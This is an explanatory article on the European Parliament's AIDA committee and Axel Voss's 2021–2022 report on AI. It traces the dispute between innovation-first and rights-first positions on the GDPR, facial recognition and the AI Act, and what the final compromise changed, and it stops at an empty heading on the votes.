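# Axel Voss's AIDA report and the dispute over innovation and rights in European AI policy, 2021–2022

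## What was the AIDA committee, and what could its report do?

AIDA, the European Parliament's Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age, worked from September 2020 to March 2022 and produced one main report. Axel Voss, a German member of the Parliament (MEP), presented the first draft in November 2021. He treated Europe's lag behind the United States and China as the main danger in AI, and he asked for light regulation and looser rules on data. Left and centre groups objected that he understated the harm AI can do to people. *How the Parliament’s AIDA Report Misdiagnoses the Risks and Benefits* (2022), a Euractiv commentary on health AI, called his approach "very permissive". Negotiators rewrote much of the text before Parliament adopted it in May 2022. The report was not binding, but the groups fought over it because Parliament was just starting work on the AI Act, the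 EU's general law on AI.

### The committee and its mandate

Parliament's standing committees do most of its work on laws, while a special committee is temporary and studies one subject. AIDA came out of a bargain in early 2020, when the three strongest political groups were dividing up the chairs of several new committees. Petitjean and Fontana, in *Artificial intelligence paralyses discussions on European Parliament special committees*, reported that the talks on AIDA had stalled over its title. The centre-left Socialists and Democrats (S&D) wanted it to cover only AI, while the liberal group, Renew Europe, wanted a wider remit over digital affairs. The final name, "Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age", looks like a compromise between the two.

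The European Parliament set up the AIDA committee in June 2020 by 574 votes to 41, with 72 abstentions. Its *Decision on setting up a special committee on artificial intelligence* gave the committee 33 members and a 12-month term. The committee was to analyse the future impact of AI on the EU economy, investigate the challenges of deploying AI and its contribution to business value and growth, and study the strategies of non-EU countries. Based on this work, it was to draw up a roadmap with common medium- and long-term objectives.

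These tasks lean towards the economy, and a rapporteur who put competitiveness first could fairly claim to be following them. But *AI Committee of European Parliament Begins Work*, from the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), quotes the same decision as also wanting the shift to digital technology to be "human-centric" and to respect the Charter of Fundamental Rights, the EU's bill of rights. So each side in the later dispute could find its own priority in the mandate.

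The committee's members elected Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian MEP from Renew Europe, as chair at their first meeting in September 2020. In March 2021, Parliament extended the committee's term by six months, according to Agence Europe's *Extension of special committees* (2021).

AIDA gathered its evidence at public hearings, some of them held jointly with a standing committee. The minutes in the European Parliament's *Audition commune sur la dimension politique extérieure de l’IA* (2021) record one such session with the Foreign Affairs Committee on 1 March 2021. Working papers followed the hearings. The European Parliament's *AIDA Working Paper on ‘AI, Agriculture and Food Security’* (2021) has the typical format, giving the main points from two expert panels and then further contributions. Six papers, dated between February and June 2021, set the structure of the final report. They covered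 health, the Green Deal (the EU's climate programme), external policy, competitiveness, the future of democracy and the labour market. Voss (2021), in *Draft report on artificial intelligence in a digital age*, used the same six subjects as his case studies, adding security to external policy. He and his critics had been through the same hearings, so they disagreed largely about how to weigh the evidence.

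### How MEPs make an own-initiative report

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has a near monopoly on proposing EU laws. Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit, then amend and adopt its proposals. MEPs can state a view outside that process by writing an own-initiative report. Ridley (2021), in *The European Parliament as legislator*, distinguishes two kinds. In a legislative own-initiative report, Parliament formally asks the Commission for a new law under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, which requires an absolute majority of all MEPs. A non-legislative report needs only a simple majority of those present, and the Treaties do not mention it. AIDA could produce only non-legislative reports.

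A committee report starts with the rapporteur, the MEP who drafts the text and leads the negotiations on it. The draft goes out under the rapporteur's name before any other group has agreed to any of it. Its length is limited, and Voss explained in a note to his draft of 2 November 2021 that this had forced him to drop many recommendations. He put the full version on his website and announced that he would table the missing paragraphs as amendments on 6 December.

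Next, the other members of the committee submit their amendments. On a long report these overlap and contradict one another, so the rapporteur negotiates with the shadow rapporteurs, who represent the other political groups. Where they can agree, they write a compromise amendment that replaces the competing ones. Most of the real change to a text happens at this stage, and it can be slow. By 10 February 2022, three months after Voss presented his draft, the negotiators had completed only the first chapter and some points of the second, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, last sticking points of Axel Voss’ report*.

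The committee then votes on the amendments and on the text as a whole, which AIDA did on 22 March 2022. Finally, the report goes to the plenary, the full Parliament, where MEPs may amend it again before they adopt or reject it. A rapporteur therefore writes the first draft and has a strong position in the negotiations, but does not control the votes. Only nine of the 33 MEPs who took part in the final committee vote came from Voss's own group, according to the roll call reprinted in the EPP Group's account of AIDA.

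The Commission must then report within three months what it has done about the specific requests in the text, and it may answer that it has done nothing. It often fails to do even this. Ridley cites a study of Parliament's legislative requests between January 2017 and May 2019, which found that the Commission replied to 66% of them, met the three-month deadline for 11%, and carried out the action it had promised in 56%. Non-legislative reports are also very common. Parliament adopted 572 of them between 2009 and 2014, compared with 19 legislative ones.

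Political scientists usually say that political groups spend months on own-initiative reports because the reports shape the agenda. Maurer and Wolf (2020), in a study for Parliament, call them a "widely underestimated" means of bringing the Commission into line with MEPs' priorities before it writes a proposal. That explanation fits AIDA only in part, since the Commission had published its AI Act proposal in April 2021, more than six months before Voss's draft. According to EU Monitor's *Own-initiative procedure (INI)*, Parliament generally avoids such reports when a proposal already exists, because it has more influence in the negotiations on the law.

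Parliament was the more likely audience. AIDA's founding decision required it to submit its findings to the standing committees, which amend legislation. Several AIDA members would also work on the AI Act, including Brando Benifei, the Italian Socialist who was already drafting Parliament's position on it. If a sentence on facial recognition or data protection survived the vote in May 2022, a political group could later quote it against its rivals.

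### Axel Voss before the draft

Voss belongs to the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the largest group in Parliament. He was best known as rapporteur for the 2019 copyright directive, which made large online platforms responsible for copyrighted works that their users upload. Opponents feared that platforms would respond by automatically filtering all uploads, and many thousands of people protested, especially in Germany. Voss had wanted more regulation of technology companies in that case, to benefit publishers, musicians and other rights holders, so he did not oppose digital rules in general.

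His record on data protection is more relevant to the AIDA report. In 2011 he was rapporteur for an own-initiative report on personal data that preceded the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, so he had seen first-hand that such a report can lead to legislation. He was a shadow rapporteur during the GDPR negotiations and, by his own account, began to doubt the law then. By March 2021 he was calling for "some type of surgery" on it, according to IAPP's *German MEP calls for GDPR update* (2021). The Dutch liberal MEP Sophie in 't Veld replied that the law was general and left plenty of flexibility.

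He set out the case at length that May in *Fixing the GDPR* (Voss, 2021). The GDPR forbids processing personal data without a legal ground, such as the person's consent. It also requires organisations to collect no more data than they need (data minimisation) and to use it only for the purpose they gave when they collected it (purpose limitation). Voss called these two principles, together with the limits on reusing data, major obstacles for AI. Training a diagnostic system, for example, requires large amounts of health data, most of which was collected for other reasons. He also complained that the law puts nearly the same duties on low-risk and high-risk processing, and on a local bakery and a global platform.

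Voss relied on evidence from his own public consultation, which drew more than 180 replies, about a third of them from companies and business associations. People who answer a politician's call for complaints are not a fair sample, and Voss stated openly that he had listed only flaws. The paper is a better guide to his thinking than to how the GDPR works. He insisted that he did not want to lower the EU's data protection standards. He wanted lawmakers to look first at what data can do for people: "Only at the second step, we should focus on the risks".

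### The AI Act proposal and the vote on policing

When Voss presented his draft, MEPs already had two texts to compare it with. One was the Commission's AI Act proposal of April 2021, which sorted uses of AI by risk. The Commission wanted to ban a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities. A larger class of high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants, decide on credit or assist the police, would have to meet requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight before reaching the market. For chatbots and deepfakes, the Commission mainly proposed a duty to tell people they are dealing with AI. There would be no new obligations for other uses.

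Hardly anyone in Parliament rejected the idea of grading rules by risk, but members disagreed about where to draw the lines and who should check compliance. Benifei objected that developers of many high-risk systems would assess their own products, which he said carried "too much of a risk of error". The Commission proposed to ban police from using real-time remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition in a street, in public places. It allowed exceptions, among them searching for missing children and preventing terrorist attacks, and campaigners against surveillance did not regard the proposal as a ban.

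The other text was Parliament's resolution of 6 October 2021 on AI in policing and criminal justice, also an own-initiative report. Its rapporteur, the Bulgarian Socialist Petar Vitanov, had included a call to ban any police processing of biometric data that leads to mass surveillance in public spaces. Computer Weekly's *MEPs approve report opposing certain uses of AI by police* describes three amendments tabled by the EPP. In the first, the group proposed replacing opposition to predictive policing with a demand for "the utmost caution". In the second, it proposed removing a moratorium on police facial recognition and asked for better technical standards and democratic oversight. The third would have permitted mass surveillance with AI where strictly necessary for specific objectives, with a judge's prior authorisation and limits on time and place.

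The attempt to delete the call for a ban failed by 259 votes to 403, with 30 abstentions, according to *Historic moment* by Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party MEP who had negotiated the text for the Greens. Parliament then adopted the whole resolution with less support than the call for a ban had received, by 377 votes to 248 with 62 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence in criminal law and its use by the police* (2021).

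Rogal (2021), in *MEPs back ban on AI-driven mass and indiscriminate surveillance*, found that all but seven EPP members had voted against the resolution, while the S&D, Renew Europe and the Greens had voted for it without exception. The split was a warning for Voss, who five weeks later had to seek a majority for his own draft among the same groups. But EPP speakers had defended facial recognition as a tool against crime and terrorism, and a liberal who voted against them on that could still agree with Voss about investment or burdens on small companies.

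### Innovation-first and rights-first

Positions in the dispute ranged between two views, labelled here innovation-first and rights-first. Innovation-first is the view that falling behind in AI is the main danger, so rules should be few and limited to proven risks. Rights-first is the view that the first task of AI law is to protect people from harmful uses, and that public trust depends on it. Most of those involved were somewhere in between.

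Vitanov came close to putting rights first when he called fundamental rights "unconditional - no ifs, no maybes", but even his supporters accepted that AI could be useful to the police. On the other side, the Belgian EPP member Tom Vandenkendelaere refused to give officers "carte blanche" and asked for a strong legal framework. In his first statement as chair, reported in the European Parliament's *New committee on Artificial Intelligence begins its work*, Tudorache promised to respect citizens' rights and eliminate discrimination while "ensuring business and industry thrive".

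The disagreement was larger than such statements can suggest, and it becomes plain when nobody yet knows how much harm a technology will do. In the policing resolution, MEPs asked for the precautionary principle to apply to every use of AI by law enforcement, so that doubt would count against deployment. Voss had made the opposite argument about the GDPR, objecting that lawmakers had acted against dangers at a stage "where the risks are still very abstract".

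## What did Voss's draft propose?

Voss wanted to make the EU a leader in AI by greatly increasing investment and placing few legal duties on most developers. He also wanted to loosen the GDPR so that companies and researchers could train AI on more personal data, but he proposed this only in the longer version of the draft that he published himself.

### The two versions

The official version has 37 pages and the full version 55. The introduction, the case studies, the comparison with the US and China and the conclusion are the same in both. All the cuts are in the fourth chapter, a "roadmap" of recommendations. Voss kept three of its sections in full, those on the legal framework for AI, on connectivity and computing power, and on research. Under every other heading he kept only the first paragraph. In the full version, he highlighted in yellow the missing paragraphs he planned to restore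 by amendment.

Because of how the text was cut, an MEP who read only the official version would have found Voss milder on data protection and harsher on policing than he was. The request to revise the GDPR was lost because it came well down a long passage on data, and several safeguards were lost for the same reason. The part on policing, for example, kept its support for live facial recognition but lost the next paragraph, in which Voss asked for protections.

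### Why Voss wanted light rules

Both versions open with a "global tech race", which Voss called a "fight for survival" for the EU. He argued that Europe still makes discoveries but fails to turn them into products, so foreign corporations take its best ideas, talent and companies. Only eight of the world's top 200 digital companies were based in the EU. He said Europe's high wages and generous welfare systems depend on its ability to compete with the rest of the world. He warned that if the EU did not act quickly, it would become a "digital colony" of China, the US and other states, and could lose its political stability and individual liberties.

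Voss then argued that the danger from AI itself was small. He set aside general AI and superintelligence as speculative, and described the vast majority of systems in use as "almost or even completely risk-free". His examples were automatic translation, gaming machines and factory robots that repeat one task. He concluded that only a very small number of uses were risky and that only those needed legislation. He also complained that many policymakers called for bans without first analysing whether a ban was necessary or proportionate.

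Counting the harmless systems is a poor way to judge how much damage the others can do, and Voss's own case studies describe serious damage, including surveillance of workers, deepfakes, voters targeted with personalised disinformation, and algorithms that learn discrimination from society. He answered that AI also provides effective countermeasures against most of these risks. One of his examples was using AI to filter fake news, but he admitted that nobody had yet made that work well, partly because divisive posts are profitable for the platforms.

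### The figures

Voss supported his claim that Europe was behind with a long comparison, which is also in both versions. These are some of the main figures:

| Measure | EU | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI, 2018 | €3.4 billion | €31 billion | €21 billion |
| Venture capital and private equity | €1.2 billion | €12.3 billion | €4.8 billion |
| Yearly public investment in AI | €1 billion | €5.1 billion | up to €6.8 billion |
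| R&D by software and computer services firms, 2019 | €12.5 billion | €100 billion | €20 billion |
| Companies among the leading 100 in AI | 4 | most of them | 3 |
| Share of AI start-ups | 22% | 40% | 11% |

The funding gap is so large that it would remain even if the estimates were well off. But Voss overstated the EU's weakness when he concluded that it trailed both rivals "in virtually every category". By his own figures, the EU had twice China's share of start-ups and one more company than China among the leading 100.

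His figure for the use of AI is weaker. Voss wrote that only 7% of all EU companies were using it. EBX News' *Are EU enterprises using Artificial Intelligence* (2021) gives the same figure for 2020, but only for enterprises employing at least ten people. Kazakova, Dunne and colleagues (2020), in *European enterprise survey on the use of technologies based on artificial intelligence*, reported that 42% of companies used at least one of ten AI technologies. They interviewed 9,640 enterprises by telephone in the EU, Norway, Iceland and the UK, including firms with as few as five employees. Voss listed this survey among the documents behind his draft but did not use its figure. Both figures leave out the US and China, so they can't show that European companies adopt AI more slowly than their rivals.

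### Duties for developers

Voss's most sweeping statements about regulation are only in the full version. In it, he asked the EU institutions to commit to "drastically reducing" the number of new laws and concentrate on reviewing and enforcing existing ones. He said lawmakers should follow the principle "as much as necessary, as little as possible". He also wanted Parliament and the Council to assess the impact of their own positions before negotiating a law. The official version has only the milder opening paragraph, which asked for digital laws to be regulations. EU regulations apply directly in every member state, unlike directives, which each country implements through its own laws.

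Both versions contain the proposals for the AI law itself. Voss wanted regulators to look at how people use a system, not at the technology inside it. They would decide whether a use was high-risk by considering how likely the worst outcome was, how severe the harm would be and whether anyone could reverse it. Companies would regulate themselves for all other uses. The Commission had also planned almost no new duties for systems that weren't high-risk, so Voss and the Commission differed mainly over how many systems should count as high-risk.

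Both versions also proposed an exclusion for business-to-business AI, which would have gone much further. Voss reasoned that two companies can settle liability and other legal questions by contract, faster and more cheaply than under a general law, and that small firms suffer most from new obligations. This works when a factory buys software to predict when its machines will fail, but less well when an employer buys software to rank job applicants, because the applicants are not party to the contract. Most of the high-risk systems in the Commission's proposal could reach the market through sales like the employer's. Voss did not say whether his exclusion would cover them.

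In both versions, Voss asked for a compulsory self-assessment of high-risk systems before they were marketed. He compared it to the CE mark, with which a manufacturer declares that a product meets EU requirements. Authorities would then monitor the market and act against violations. The Commission had already proposed self-assessment for many of these systems. Voss added a warning that heavier checks could make companies' business models unviable.

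In both versions, he also wanted to soften some of the standards developers would have to meet. He asked lawmakers to revisit the requirement that training data be "complete and free of errors", since no data set is free of bias. He argued that developers could not always explain how a system reached its result, and that lawmakers should weigh any duty to explain it against trade secrets. He proposed making a few ethical principles mandatory, such as avoiding harm and respecting human dignity. Most companies would only be encouraged to follow good practices such as transparency.

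Both versions include regulatory sandboxes, but the official one mentions them only briefly, as a way to help universities and a planned European research centre. In the full version, Voss wrote that developers would experiment "outside the strict application of regulatory rules" while authorities supervised them, and that the tests could also show which existing laws hindered innovation. In Mangin's spring 2022 interview, *'AI Act', Axel Voss fears impact of GDPR on provision of quality*, he said that sandboxes might make up for some of the GDPR's restrictions.

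In both versions, Voss preferred to have a European AI Board supervise the new rules rather than a "costly" new agency. He wanted the board to include the EU's fundamental rights agency, a consumer body and the standards organisations as well as the national authorities.

### The "limited revision" of the GDPR

In both versions Voss complained that the GDPR's principles conflict with AI that learns from data, and that national authorities interpret them differently. Only the full version contained a remedy, a "limited revision" to "replace or reinterpret" several key concepts, including purpose limitation, data minimisation and informed consent.

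Suppose a hospital has 50,000 chest scans that its doctors took to treat patients, and now wants to train a model that detects lung tumours. Under purpose limitation, it may reuse personal data only in ways compatible with the purpose for which it collected them. The hospital must therefore decide whether training a model is compatible with treating patients, and the answer is less clear if a company will sell the model. Because health data are sensitive, the hospital must meet an extra condition, such as obtaining explicit consent or relying on a law that permits research. Asking thousands of former patients for consent would be slow, and some will have moved or died.

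Data minimisation then limits the hospital to the data it needs. Names and addresses do not help a model find tumours, so the hospital must remove them. A patient's age or smoking history might make the model more accurate, but the team cannot know this before trying. Voss's main complaint was that the law requires developers to decide beforehand which data they need, when they often find out only by training on them.

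*The impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on artificial intelligence* (Sartor, 2020), a study for Parliament that Voss listed among his sources, reads both principles as less restrictive than Voss suggested. The GDPR presumes that reuse for statistical purposes is compatible with the original purpose. Sartor thought lawyers should also distinguish between learning general patterns from many people's data and using data to judge one person. Minimisation could mean making the data harder to link to individuals, without necessarily reducing the amount. The hospital might then keep all 50,000 scans and replace the names with codes. The coded scans would still count as personal data, because anyone with the key could reverse the coding.

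Voss wanted more certainty than this. He asked for a separate chapter on health in the GDPR. He also wanted the right to opt out to be enough when public bodies or public-private partnerships train AI for the public good. The hospital could then use every scan except those of patients who had objected. Elsewhere he proposed replacing data minimisation with "data sovereignty", under which people would decide for themselves how others use their data. The two proposals are hard to reconcile, because a patient who never hears about the project has not decided how the hospital uses their data.

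The word "limited" understated the revision. Data minimisation bars a company from collecting more data than it needs even when its customers agree, and that protection would probably have disappeared if their decision were enough. But in the same passage Voss admitted that AI can sometimes re-identify people in anonymised data, and he asked for funding for research on ways to train models without exposing personal data.

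### Police and the military

A month after Parliament called for a ban on mass biometric surveillance, Voss urged police in both versions of his draft to make full use of "real-time facial recognition in select locations" against serious crime. He did not say who would select the locations or for how long, although in October his own group had proposed a judge's authorisation and limits on time and place. He asked for police AI to count as high-risk, with "sufficient safeguards", only in the full version.

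Voss argued that well-made algorithms could be more neutral than human officers, although he had written earlier in the same text that there is "no such thing as a completely impartial and objective algorithm". He also listed illegal parking and welfare fraud among the good uses of biometric AI, and neither is usually a serious crime.

In both versions, Voss wanted to exempt AI used exclusively for military or national security purposes from civilian AI law. He argued that Europe's adversaries would not accept similar limits. The Commission's proposal already excluded purely military systems, so his main addition was national security. That term can cover domestic intelligence services, whose surveillance may affect people inside the EU.

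### Where Voss wanted more regulation

Voss also wanted some new regulation. Both versions propose strict liability for high-risk AI, under which operators must pay for damage even if the victim cannot prove fault. These operators would also have to take out insurance. Voss presented this as a limited addition for cases that existing law did not cover. Victims of low-risk systems would have a weaker right, because the law would presume that the operator was at fault but the operator could try to prove otherwise. Voss also wanted developers of high-risk systems to keep secure logs of what the algorithms did and to build in "kill switches" that would let a person stop the system at any moment.

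These proposals fit Voss's general approach, which was to make it easy to put a product on the market and then hold someone liable if it caused harm. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful without the state checking each system first. It is less useful against harms that are hard to express in money, such as the effect of constant surveillance on people who want to join a protest.

Several stricter proposals are only in the full version. Voss called for compulsory cybersecurity rules for all digital products, from development to the end of their use. He wanted consumers to have the right, at least in some cases, to know when an algorithm was making a decision about them and to insist that a human review it. In the official version, he called in general terms for reforming competition law to counter abuses of market power. In the full version, he added more money for competition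 authorities, interim measures against dominant companies and clear rules of conduct for them. He also wanted to allow more mergers between EU companies, which could create new dominant European firms.

Both versions express concern about lethal weapons that act without human oversight, but only the full version calls for a binding international treaty on them. The treaty would require a person to be "in the loop" or "on the loop". "In the loop" usually means that a person approves each attack, and "on the loop" that a person supervises the weapon and can intervene. The treaty might therefore have allowed a weapon to choose its own targets as long as someone could stop it.

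### Did regulation put Europe behind?

Voss's figures show that Europe had less capital, fewer specialists and a more divided market than the US, but not that regulation was the reason. In both versions, Voss listed high regulatory burdens as one cause of Europe's falling competitiveness, along with funding, research, skills, infrastructure, data, legal certainty and common rules. He did not estimate how much each mattered. In his chapter on competitiveness, he most directly blamed a lack of funding, saying that most European industries were behind because current funding was "merely a drop in the ocean". When he summed up Europe's weakness for the press, in a statement in the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence*, he said that the EU lacked market power, investment and research capacity, and did not mention regulation.

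Timing is a problem for the argument too. The GDPR began to apply in May 2018, so the investment figures for that year cover only its first seven months, and the AI Act was still a proposal when Voss wrote. Older rules may have held companies back, since Europe had a data protection directive from 1995. To show this, Voss needed to compare investment before and after a rule changed, or compare companies that had to follow it with similar ones that did not, but he did neither.

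Some of Voss's own evidence counts against the claim that strict data rules held Europe back in AI. He wrote that northern Europe was very advanced in AI "even by global standards", while the south and east lagged behind. All these countries had the same GDPR, though their authorities applied it differently. He also described Brexit as a severe setback because the EU had lost London, with its 1,000 AI companies. London had grown into a major centre while the UK was subject to EU law. Strict data rules might have slowed every European country, but they cannot explain most of the difference between them.

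Companies themselves also put other problems first. In the survey by Kazakova and colleagues, 57% named difficulty hiring people with the right skills as a major barrier to adopting AI, 52% the cost of adoption and 49% the cost of adapting their processes. Liability for damage and strict standards for exchanging data were each named by 33%, and the need for new laws or regulation by 29%. Only 20% named a lack of internal data. These answers are a limited test of Voss's case, because most companies buy AI from others rather than train it themselves. A developer of medical software would probably worry more about data than a shop that uses a chatbot. The survey does support Voss on liability, which was the most frequently named barrier when the researchers looked at each technology separately.

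The draft makes two different complaints about regulation. One is that rules are too strict. Voss blamed "overly cautious safety standards", for example, for making new products unprofitable. The other, to which he gave more space, is that rules are unclear, contradictory or missing. He wrote that companies could not tell whether a product would later be found illegal, that national authorities disagreed with one another, and that some sectors had no common standards. A good common law might solve these problems, but having fewer laws would not necessarily do so.

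Sartor drew a similar distinction for the GDPR. He concluded that it needed no major changes, because authorities could interpret it in a way that neither seriously hindered AI nor put EU companies at a disadvantage. But he found it full of vague terms, and uncertainty about what the law requires, combined with large fines, could stop small companies from trying new things. He recommended detailed guidance from the data protection authorities. He analyzed what the GDPR permits as a matter of law and did not measure what companies had done under it.

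Voss wanted to change the law itself, though he expected a revision to take years. In the interview with Mangin, he said that unresolved questions about the GDPR were "driving our developers out of the EU", but gave no numbers. On his website, he warned that the AI Act could become "a second GDPR costs disaster" and asked Parliament's research service for a new estimate of the costs. His best evidence came from health research, where he argued that extra consent requirements and differing national interpretations had delayed discoveries. This is his only complaint about data law with a footnote, which cites a 2021 document on international transfers of health data.

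## What did critics object to, and what was changed?

Critics on the left and in the centre thought Voss exaggerated Europe's weakness and understated the harm AI can do. In the negotiations they removed his call to revise the GDPR, kept facial recognition out of the text and added the precautionary principle. Voss saved most of his economic argument. All four groups that had split over police AI the previous October could accept the result.

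### Who objected

Bertuzzi (2022) reported in *EU lawmakers adopt recommendations on Artificial Intelligence* that "progressive political groups" had criticised the draft's overall narrative for focusing too much on international competition and portraying the EU as inevitably falling behind.

MEPs who spoke under their own names were more guarded. Mangin's *Artificial intelligence, last sticking points of Axel Voss' report debated* covered a committee debate on 10 February 2022. Benifei welcomed improvements to the first chapter but said a lot of work remained on issues that mattered to the S&D. Pernando Barrena, a Spanish member of The Left, complained that negotiators had not yet obtained "all the safeguards for the preservation of democracy". Voss replied that the same few issues always caused the disagreement. He listed data protection and the GDPR, geopolitics, data generated by AI,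 and whether to mention China by name. He also said the liberals had tried to compromise.

Benifei and Voss both wanted a "human-centred" approach, a term Voss had used in his draft. Voss wrote that such an approach would use AI for its benefits "instead of focusing on threats". Benifei had safeguards in mind, and argued that the public would not trust AI without them.

MEPs had until noon on 16 December 2021 to propose changes, and they tabled more than 1,100. The first, printed in the European Parliament's *Projet de rapport sur l’intelligence artificielle à l’ère du numérique* (2021), came from The Left. Voss's draft opened with a list of treaty articles on the single market, consumers, industry and research. The Left proposed adding Article 16, on the right to the protection of personal data, and the final text includes it. The addition has no legal effect, but it was an early sign of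 the main dispute.

The negotiators merged most of the competing proposals into compromise amendments. AIDA adopted all of them on 22 March 2022, according to the European Parliament's *Procès-verbal de la réunion du mardi 22 mars 2022* (2022). The table compares Voss's draft with the European Parliament's *Report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* (2022), which the committee then sent to the plenary.

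| Subject | Voss's draft | Committee's final text |
|---|---|---|
| If Europe does not act | It becomes a "digital colony of China, the US and other states" | It has to "follow rules and standards set by others" |
| Risky uses of AI | "only a very small number of use cases" | "some use cases" |
| Superintelligence | "significant doubts" that it is possible | "doubts" remain, but AI already causes "racial and sex discrimination" |
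| Uncertainty about new uses | Policymakers call for "categorical bans" without enough analysis | Lawmakers should "take due account of the precautionary principle" |
| GDPR in health research | Its "time and purpose limitations" cause legal uncertainty | The EU needs its "efficient and uniform application" |
| Collecting biometric data | "highly appropriate and beneficial" | "intrusive and damaging or beneficial" |
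| Bias | No algorithm is "completely impartial and objective" | Biases "can sometimes be corrected" |
| Autonomous weapons | Concern about systems "without human oversight" | Parliament has repeatedly called for "an international ban" |

### The race with the US and China

When Voss presented the draft in November 2021, he warned that without action "EU values will be marginalised" and European companies sidelined, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence development, draft ‘Voss’ report presented to European Parliament*. His opening chapter contained no proposals, but it mattered to his critics because treating AI policy as a "fight for survival" would leave little time for safeguards.

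The negotiators changed the "global tech race" to "global competition" and cut the reference to a fight for survival. They also gave a different reason for competing in the committee's text, which says Europe needs a strong AI industry partly so that it can shape the rules in other countries, including those that protect fundamental rights. They added "some corporate actors" to Voss's warning about authoritarian states using digital tools to manipulate people.

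They also corrected some of Voss's figures. He had written that AI would add more than €11 billion to the world economy by 2030, which should have been €11 trillion. He had claimed that 7% of all EU companies used AI, a figure they limited to companies with at least ten employees. Newer figures for venture capital and private equity put the EU at €2.8 billion in 2019, not €1.2 billion, which reduced the American lead from about ten to one to less than five to one.

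Although some changes made Europe look stronger, the negotiators also dropped figures that put the EU ahead of China on its share of start-ups, its number of companies among the leading 100 and its purchases of AI companies. EU firms had made 30 such purchases in 2020, and Chinese firms three. The negotiators kept the main point about money, that the EU was investing too little, and cited a European Investment Bank estimate that put the shortfall in AI and blockchain at €5–10 billion a year.

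The two sides compromised on China. The negotiators removed a passage about Chinese nationals leading international standards bodies and changed China's "standard offensive" to "standards activism". But the text still named China and said that several of the standards it promoted, particularly on government surveillance, conflicted with human rights.

Voss did not change his mind. In the plenary debate in May he again warned that Europeans could end up with "the status of digital colonies", according to Science|Business' *Parliament gives EU a push to move faster on artificial intelligence* (2022).

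### Risk and discrimination

The complaint that Voss took discrimination too lightly is only partly fair. He had acknowledged that algorithms learn discrimination from society and make it worse. His critics had a better case against his conclusions. He questioned the demand for error-free training data and blamed some bias on "overly strict data protection provisions", which can leave developers with too little data.

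The negotiators agreed that small data sets can cause bias, but they cut the reference to data protection and added a lack of diversity among developers as another cause. They asked for several layers of technical checks on AI systems and for requirements on training data. In health care, they wanted impartial checks of algorithms and data.

A week before the committee vote, Laure Baudrihaye-Gerard of Fair Trials, a group that campaigns on criminal justice, said at a Euractiv event that people should "shake off the image that technology is somehow neutral". She was talking about AI in general, but Voss had argued that well-made police algorithms could be more neutral than officers.

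The most important change of principle concerned how to respond to uncertainty. Both texts start from the problem that politicians struggle to understand what new AI systems will do. Voss saw this as a reason to avoid hasty bans, while the committee concluded that lawmakers should take the precautionary principle into account, as MEPs had already requested for police use of AI.

However, the change was smaller than it looks. In one place the committee wanted precaution only "when justified". In the paragraph after its main statement on precaution, it kept Voss's demand that lawmakers analyse proportionality and necessity before they regulate, and called for this analysis to be "exhaustive". Precaution and exhaustive analysis will often conflict, because the evidence such an analysis needs may not yet exist for a new technology, which is when precaution matters most. The committee did not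 say which should take priority.

The new wording was much firmer on some uses of AI. Voss was "concerned" about AI surveillance of workers, while the committee condemned it and said employers should not be allowed to do it. Voss had rejected "unrestricted" large-scale scoring of citizens by public authorities. The committee rejected any large-scale scoring of citizens, whether by public authorities or private companies.

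### Data protection

Voss lost most clearly on the GDPR. Bertuzzi reported that left-to-centre MEPs insisted on removing his calls to reform it, and that the negotiators instead used wording from the Commission's existing data strategy.

The committee's text still says that European developers face a problem their American and Chinese rivals do not, and that they often have too little high-quality data to train and test their systems. Voss had partly blamed "strict data protection rules", but the negotiators blamed the incomplete single market. They also replaced his statement that AI is at odds with purpose limitation and data minimisation with one saying that it would be useful for national authorities to interpret the rules in the same way.

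This answers only half of Voss's complaint. A hospital that wants to train a model on old chest scans would benefit if every national authority gave it the same answer, but they could all still refuse. The committee's main practical offer was the planned European health data space, a common system for sharing health data, which it hoped would help researchers while protecting patients' rights. The system could make data easier to find and combine, but the law would still determine whether a hospital could use them.

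The Greens also wanted developers to have more data, but from large companies. Damian Boeselager, a German Green, welcomed the "strong language" on access for researchers, start-ups and small firms. He wanted to stop the concentration in the data economy from spreading to AI. Voss shared this worry about dominant firms, so the two sides disagreed more about whether people should give up some control over their data than about whether developers needed data.

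### Police and biometric data

The negotiators removed Voss's support for live facial recognition but did not add the ban his opponents wanted. Bertuzzi wrote that they left the issue out altogether and that Voss kept his text on other police uses of AI. Colleagues had accused Voss of trying to link the report to the AI Act, the law that would actually regulate facial recognition.

Some MEPs who were not hostile to police AI also preferred to leave the question for later. In the February debate, Andrus Ansip, the Estonian shadow rapporteur for Renew Europe, argued that the report should not deal with law enforcement because Parliament would have to debate it anyway. He also called for a positive attitude to AI.

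Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, made a stronger argument against even limited use of remote biometric identification. He pointed out that it requires a huge technical infrastructure and said that once this exists, "it will be like the wind that we cannot stop". Voss's restriction to "select locations" does not meet this objection, because a later government could use the same cameras and databases more widely.

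The committee responded to some of this concern. It warned that certain AI technologies make mass surveillance possible, and it dropped illegal parking and welfare fraud from the list of good uses for biometric AI. It still saw potential in AI that helps the police fight crime, but asked for full respect for fundamental rights, strict democratic oversight and human oversight.

### What Voss kept

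Voss kept the structure of his draft, including its six case studies and roadmap to 2030. According to Bertuzzi, he also kept the emphasis on the benefits of AI, the risk-based approach and regulatory sandboxes. The committee agreed with him that rules should not create "unjustified barriers" for European companies, and that legal uncertainty was holding many of them back.

Voss also recovered some of the material he had cut to meet the length limit. His proposal for an EU Cyber Defence Agency had appeared only in the full version on his website. In May, the ALDE Party (2022), the European party to which many of Renew Europe's MEPs belong, listed the agency among the report's recommendations.

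The text contained so much of both positions that it could support very different headlines. On the day of the committee vote, Voss's own group published *Artificial Intelligence can increase European productivity by 11 to 37% by 2035* (EPP Group, 2022). The figure comes from his draft, but the negotiators had removed it from the labour market chapter. By contrast, the legal journal eucrim titled its summary of the resolution *MEPs Warn against Mass Surveillance through AI* (Pingen, 2022).

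### The votes

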